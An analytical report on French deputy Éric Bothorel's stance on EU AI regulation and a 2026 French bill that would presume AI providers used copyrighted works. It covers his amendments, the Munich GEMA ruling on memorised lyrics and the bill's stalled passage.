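Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reported that Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, who led the European Parliament's working group on AI, welcomed the code as a "first level of protection" but worried about how it would work in practice. They did not yet know whether the large developers would sign. Most did, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety.

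### From a legislative pause to deeper reform

French politicians continued to disagree about how much the EU should regulate. At a meeting of the parliamentary office OPECST on 28 November 2024, Alexandre Sabatou said the law should regulate the uses of AI, not the technology. Senator Corinne Narassiguin responded to concerns about regulation by saying that companies can use EU rules to show customers that their products are sound. OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 198* (2024) lists Bothorel as excused, so the unanimous vote for the office's AI report cannot be attributed to him.

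The government sent the Commission its own requests in a paper dated 20 January 2025. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* that the government wanted the Commission to update the computing threshold for systemic risk, agreed in the 2023 negotiations, before the duties on model developers began to apply on 2 August. There is a reasonable case for this, since a fixed threshold covers more models as developers use more computation. The threshold had not changed by 2 August.

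Otherwise France asked for a "legislative pause", in which the Commission would finish the code of practice and write guidelines to help companies comply, without changing the law. France was more cautious on copyright, because its culture ministry tended to side with rightsholders and its economy ministry with start-ups such as Mistral. The paper therefore asked only for a balance between trade secrets and authors' rights in the Commission's template for summarising training data.

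On 24 September 2025 the Assembly's economic affairs committee discussed a report on AI and the competitiveness of French companies. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 130* (2025) does not list Bothorel among the members present or excused. It contains no written account of the debate, which is available only on video.

Two months later the Commission itself proposed to amend the Act. Most obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. The Commission proposed postponing these obligations until December 2027 at the latest for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Among other changes, it also proposed lighter requirements for some mid-sized companies.

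By January 2026 France no longer wanted a pause. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *France seeks to split AI Act delay from changes* that it was seeking other governments' support to separate the delay from the rest of the package. This would let the EU pass the delay in time for August and negotiate more far-reaching changes without the same deadline. Other governments doubted this was the best approach.

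## 2026: Bothorel against a French presumption that AI firms used protected works

Bothorel's most detailed statements on generative AI concern a Senate bill that would make it easier for authors to prove that an AI company used their work. He agreed that authors needed protection, but he tried to delete the bill's only article because he thought it unenforceable, at odds with EU law and likely to produce little except lawsuits. On 2 June 2026 the Assembly's cultural affairs committee rejected eleven of his amendments, and he withdrew a twelfth. The full chamber never voted on the amendments he tabled next, because deputies ran out of time to debate the bill in June and again in November.

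### The bill and the case for it

In June 2025 the culture and economy ministries opened talks between rightsholders and AI companies. The talks failed, and the Senate's *Présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d'IA* presents the presumption bill as the response to their failure. Six senators from several parties tabled the bill on 12 December 2025, and the Senate passed it unanimously on 8 April 2026.

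The operative part of the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative à l’instauration d’une présomption d’utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026) is one sentence, which the committee left unchanged. In any civil dispute, a work protected by copyright or a related right "is presumed to have been used" by the provider of the AI model or system, "unless proven otherwise", as soon as a clue (*indice*) makes that use plausible (*vraisemblable*). The clue must relate to the system's development, deployment or output. Related rights include those of performers, producers and press publishers. A second paragraph applies the rule to cases already before the courts that have not ended in a final judgment.

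Supporters of the presumption argue that authors lack access to evidence, because they don't know what a developer trained its model on and the developer does. Maurel (2026), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles*, argued that neither the opt-out nor the AI Act's public summary of training data solves this problem. Under the Commission's template for that summary, a developer lists only the top 10% of the web domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

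Emmanuel Maurel, the left-wing deputy and rapporteur for the bill, called the presumption a second-best solution. He would prefer full transparency and a rule requiring developers to ask permission first, but only the EU can impose either. He expected developers facing the presumption to keep better records and to buy licences before anyone sued them. Adami, the French performers' rights society, called the bill an essential tool for artists in its statement *Vote transpartisan de la proposition de loi IA au Sénat* (2026).

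The Conseil d'État, which advised the Senate on the bill in March, found no conflict with EU law or the Constitution. Under EU case law, each member state sets its own rules of evidence for lawsuits over EU rights, within limits. The Conseil also stressed that the court would presume only that the company had used the work, and would still have to decide whether that use was illegal.

### A novelist sues the maker of a chatbot

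Suppose a novelist finds that a writing assistant reproduces three paragraphs of her book almost word for word. A small company in Nantes sells the assistant, which runs on a language model trained by an American firm. The novelist, whose publisher had opted out of data mining, sues the Nantes company. The table shows what each side would have to prove under current law, under the bill and under four of Bothorel's amendments, all of which the committee rejected.

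| Rules | The novelist | The company in Nantes |
|---|---|---|
| Current law | Must prove that the company used her novel | Need prove nothing unless her evidence is convincing |
| The bill | Must produce one clue that makes use plausible | Must prove that it did not use the novel |
| AC1 (model providers only) | Same as current law, but she could use the easier test against the American developer | Same as current law |
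| AC2 (model providers only) | Same as the bill | Same as the bill |
| AC9 (no presumption if the provider respects Article 53) | Same as the bill | Escapes the presumption if it respects the transparency duties in Article 53 |
| AC10 (no application to pending cases) | Same as the bill for a new case; same as current law if she had already sued | Same as the bill for a new case; same as current law if she had already sued |

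A French civil court can already infer a fact from clues, but only if they are serious, precise and consistent with one another. The three copied paragraphs might meet that test. The bill would matter more if she had only weaker evidence, such as proof that the American firm had downloaded a pirate library containing her book. If the firm failed to disprove use, it could still argue that the data-mining exception made the use lawful. The opt-out would then count heavily in her favour.

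The company in Nantes never saw the training data, so it would need the American firm's help to clear itself. In *Amendement N° AC1*, Bothorel (2026) wanted to confine the presumption to model providers for this kind of reason. He warned that a broad scope would halt the growth of the French AI industry, and disclosed that he had worked on the text with the Fédération française des télécoms, the telecoms trade body.

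Maurel replied that the Conseil d'État had asked for systems to be included, to match the AI Act's definitions. Companies that sell systems can adapt a model, add content to it and profit from the result, so leaving them out would invite evasion. He also told the committee that organisations such as the armed forces ministry and the public employment service would easily clear themselves. That reassurance doesn't cover the company in Nantes, which sells an AI system, while those organisations only use them. AC1 addressed a real problem but went further than necessary, because the presumption could have covered system providers only for material they had added themselves.

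*Amendement N° AC2* (Bothorel, 2026) gives the same justification, but it would have made no difference to the novelist because it inserts the words "of models" into a cross-reference that cites the law by its title. *Amendement N° AC3* (Bothorel, 2026) proposes the same change to the title itself, and the committee rejected that as well.

AC9 would have changed the most. In *Amendement N° AC9*, Bothorel (2026) thought it disproportionate to burden companies that already met the EU's transparency duties. But if the novelist sued the American developer, the developer could defeat the presumption by publishing a summary that might never mention her book or her publisher. The bill's supporters want the presumption because that summary is inadequate. The amendment is also unclear about the company in Nantes, to which Article 53 does not ordinarily apply. Bothorel acknowledged part of the difficulty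 when he wrote that the drafting itself showed how incongruous it was to legislate nationally on a subject the EU already regulated.

Bothorel (2026), *Amendement N° AC10*, objects that companies would face demands for evidence that did not exist when they built their systems. This is a fair concern for a developer that kept poor records in 2023, but AC10 would protect that developer only in cases already under way. If the novelist sued the day after the law took effect, the developer would face the presumption with the same missing records.

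### Bothorel's case for deleting the article

Bothorel first tried to delete the article in committee with amendment AC4. According to the Assemblée nationale record of the debate, he called the protection of authors a real issue and the bill a poor answer to it. After the committee rejected AC4, he tabled a much longer version for the full chamber. In *Amendement N° 12*, Bothorel (2026) predicted that the law had a good chance of passing and was even more likely to be unenforceable.

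He cited France's record on digital legislation as evidence. The government had never issued the decrees needed to apply a 2023 law on children's access to social media, and deputies had rewritten the main article of its successor four times. After France gave press publishers a right to payment from platforms, the publishers had to negotiate with Google again to stay in its search results. A bill to bring EU cybersecurity rules into French law had been waiting for a date in the Assembly since September 2025.

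The comparison with the 2023 law is weak because the presumption needs no decree, so a judge could apply it as soon as it took effect. The press example is better. On 19 November 2026, Parliament adopted a law that lets the regulator Arcom demand data from platforms, punish them and set the payment, according to Boero (2026), in *Droits voisins*. This supports Bothorel's view that the original right was too weak, although Parliament responded by strengthening it.

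A more serious practical objection is that a company may be unable to prove it did not use a work. A columnist made this case in Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), arguing that the bill would multiply lawsuits and penalise French AI. Maurel answered that tracing training data is the developer's responsibility. Béatrice Piron, a deputy from the centre-right party Horizons who supported the bill against most of her group, said that a register of the data would be enough. A developer with a complete archive could search it for a novel, but would have more trouble if the only clue were a resemblance in style, which Maurel's report accepts as a possible trigger for the presumption. Jean Bodart, whose group backed the bill with reservations, pointed out that a model can pick up an author's style without processing that author's works.

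Bothorel's second main argument was that the EU already had the AI Act, an office to enforce it and a code of practice, and that France should not set that framework aside alone in a few lines. He cited the Conseil national des barreaux, which represents French lawyers and had warned of legal uncertainty and an unfair burden of proof. Maurel cited an open letter in which the lawyer Jean Castelain defended the Conseil d'État's opinion. It is less clear than Bothorel suggested that the presumption would duplicate EU rules, since the AI Act specifies what developers must document and publish but does not settle the burden of proof in a French copyright case. A developer would, however, face a stricter rule of evidence in France than in a member state without a presumption.

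Bothorel and Maurel largely agreed that the bill would work through the threat of litigation. Bothorel wrote that deputies knew the text would achieve nothing directly but hoped to make AI companies choose between negotiating and facing a mass of lawsuits. He compared this to Don Corleone's offer that nobody could refuse. Maurel also saw the threat of court action as a reason for companies to sign licences, but he doubted that the bill would overload the courts, because lawsuits are expensive for authors. The Socialist deputy Arthur Delaporte said that the prospect of the law had already restarted negotiations.

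### Does the bill end the opt-out?

Amendment 12 reduces the bill to four propositions: every work is presumed to have been copied unless the provider proves otherwise; this presumption covers the past, present and future; creators can no longer refuse the use of their work; and they must sue AI companies and hope to win. Bothorel himself calls this summary "somewhat caricatural".

The first proposition leaves out the text's requirement for a clue. A court would presume use only of the work in dispute, and only after the claimant had produced something that made its use plausible. That requirement is easy to meet, and Prisca Thevenot, from Bothorel's group, tried to require a set of serious and consistent clues instead. But without it, a novelist could sue any AI company with no evidence. The second proposition is closer to the text, which covers pending cases and has no cut-off date for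 training.

The claim about the opt-out is wrong, because the bill does not amend the article of the intellectual property code that lets rightsholders refuse data mining. Two of Bothorel's own amendments confirm this. *Amendement N° AC8* (Bothorel, 2026) would have reserved the presumption for rightsholders who had opted out, which makes sense only if they could still do so. In amendment 24, tabled for the full chamber and bearing the same date as amendment 12, he wrote that the bill in no way changed the rules on data mining.

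AC8 had some logic, since mining is generally lawful where nobody has objected. But it would have denied the presumption to a novelist who had never opted out, even if the developer had taken her book from a pirate site, a case the exception does not cover. The committee rejected AC8. It also rejected Bothorel's *Amendement N° AC12* (2026), which would have required a government report within nine months on whether fear of lawsuits was leading companies to stop using the mining exception.

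The fourth proposition is largely fair. The presumption applies only in court, and the bill contains no licensing scheme, so an author who wants payment would have to sue or rely on companies' fear of being sued.

### Better opt-outs and collective licences

Bothorel wanted publishers to routinely use robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a website crawlers may visit. He took his proposals from a 2024 note by PEReN, the French state's centre of expertise on digital regulation. Publishers could specify the purposes for which crawlers may use their pages, and so refuse AI training even by crawlers they did not know about. They would also compare their visitor logs with records kept by the crawlers' operators. These measures would make refusals clearer and compliance easier to check, but they would not address past training or copies on pirate sites.

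To pay creators, he imagined a "SACEM of data", named after the society that collects royalties for French songwriters. Whenever an AI system generated something, a share of the value would go to the thousands of creators from whose works the model had learned its style or syntax. He did not explain how anyone would calculate those shares. He saw early signs of such a system in press licensing deals and in the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI. The lawsuit is an awkward example for him because it suggests that litigation can push companies towards licences, as the bill's supporters hope. Maurel counted only a few deals in France, nearly all with the press, including OpenAI's with *Le Monde* and Mistral's with Agence France-Presse. Maillard (2026), in *Amendement N° 26*, offered a more concrete incentive by exempting AI providers that had signed an agreement with rightsholders' organisations.

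Bothorel also suggested borrowing from Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to require transparency and access to algorithms. Article 34 mainly requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the risks they create, while Article 40 covers access to data and explanations of algorithms. He drafted no amendment on the idea, and it would be hard to pursue through French law given his own argument that only the EU could regulate the transparency of training data.

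Bothorel also relied on a report by the German MEP Axel Voss, which the European Parliament adopted by a large majority in March 2026. He wrote that the Commission had promised to turn it into rules quickly and that the report did not encourage "national tinkering". He warned against quoting only the convenient parts, but he left out Parliament's call for a rebuttable presumption of use where AI companies are not fully transparent. Parliament wanted this presumption to carry the legal consequences of infringement, which goes further than the French bill. The resolution therefore supports his preference for European action but not his objection to reversing the burden of proof. It is not binding, and Maurel expected a revision of EU law to take three to five years.

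### The Munich ruling and amendment 24

Bothorel turned only one alternative into a full legal text, and it comes from Germany. GEMA, a German music collecting society, sued two OpenAI companies because ChatGPT reproduced protected song lyrics almost unchanged in response to simple prompts. OpenAI replied that its models store no specific training texts, that users are responsible for what they prompt, and that the data-mining exception covered any copying. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour.

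Bothorel (2026), in *Amendement N° 24*, sets out the reasoning:

1. The court compared the lyrics in the training data with ChatGPT's answers. They were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, so the model had memorised them.
2. Memorised lyrics are a reproduction under EU copyright law, even if the model holds them only as probabilities, because people can retrieve them with technical tools.
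3. The mining exception covers copies made to prepare a body of text for analysis. It does not cover lasting copies inside the model, which harm the author's ability to exploit the work.
4. OpenAI was responsible for the answers, not the users, because it had chosen the training data and ran the models.

Bothorel cited the last point in support of AC1, adding that the court had blamed the owners of models "and not systems". But OpenAI both trained the model and ran the chatbot. The court had to choose between OpenAI and its users, so its ruling doesn't establish who would be liable if the novelist sued the company in Nantes.

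Amendment 24 would replace the presumption with a sentence stating that memorisation in generative language models "can be considered a reproduction". Bothorel described the addition as superfluous but helpful to judges. The novelist, who can make the assistant repeat her paragraphs, could use it to argue that the mining exception does not apply, even if her publisher had never opted out. In that respect, the amendment could help her more than the bill would. It would do little for an author whose book was used in training but never appears recognisably in the output, and it would not cover image or music generators that are not language models.

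Bothorel acknowledged in June 2026 that the Munich ruling was not final. French courts do not have to follow it in any case. The EU's Court of Justice is considering related questions from a Hungarian court about a chatbot and press articles, including whether the mining exception applies. Maurel expected that judgment in early 2027. It would carry far more weight in France than the Munich ruling.

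### No vote in the full Assembly

In the committee debate, Sarah Legrain, of La France insoumise, accused the tech lobby of writing Bothorel's amendments. He answered that "lobbyist" was not a dirty word and that Elon Musk would hardly consider him a great friend of tech. Within his own group, Céline Calvez supported the presumption, while Thevenot opposed the text. Rassemblement National deputies also opposed it, fearing it would drive away investment.

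The full Assembly was due to debate the bill on 11 June, a day reserved for Maurel's group. By then deputies had filed more than a hundred amendments, as Burnod (2026) reported in *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*, and the Assembly never got to the bill. Amendments 12 and 24 therefore lapsed without a debate or vote.

The Socialists scheduled the bill for their reserved day, 19 November. Mistral and Afnum, a digital industry association, were still campaigning against it, according to Satellifacts' *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (2026). Boero (2026) noted in *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* that industry groups warned that some AI models might leave France but named none. Maurel had already dismissed such warnings in June, recalling that people had said the same about Netflix when France wanted streaming services to invest in European productions.

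On 18 November the cultural affairs committee approved a compromise amendment. Rassemblement National then filed a series of changes to it. Burnod (2026), in *PPL Darcos*, described these as another attempt to slow the bill after earlier efforts by Bothorel's group. The next day the Assembly again ran out of time to examine the bill, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026). Bothorel is not known to have taken a position on the compromise. If the Assembly passes an amended text, the bill will have to return to the Senate.
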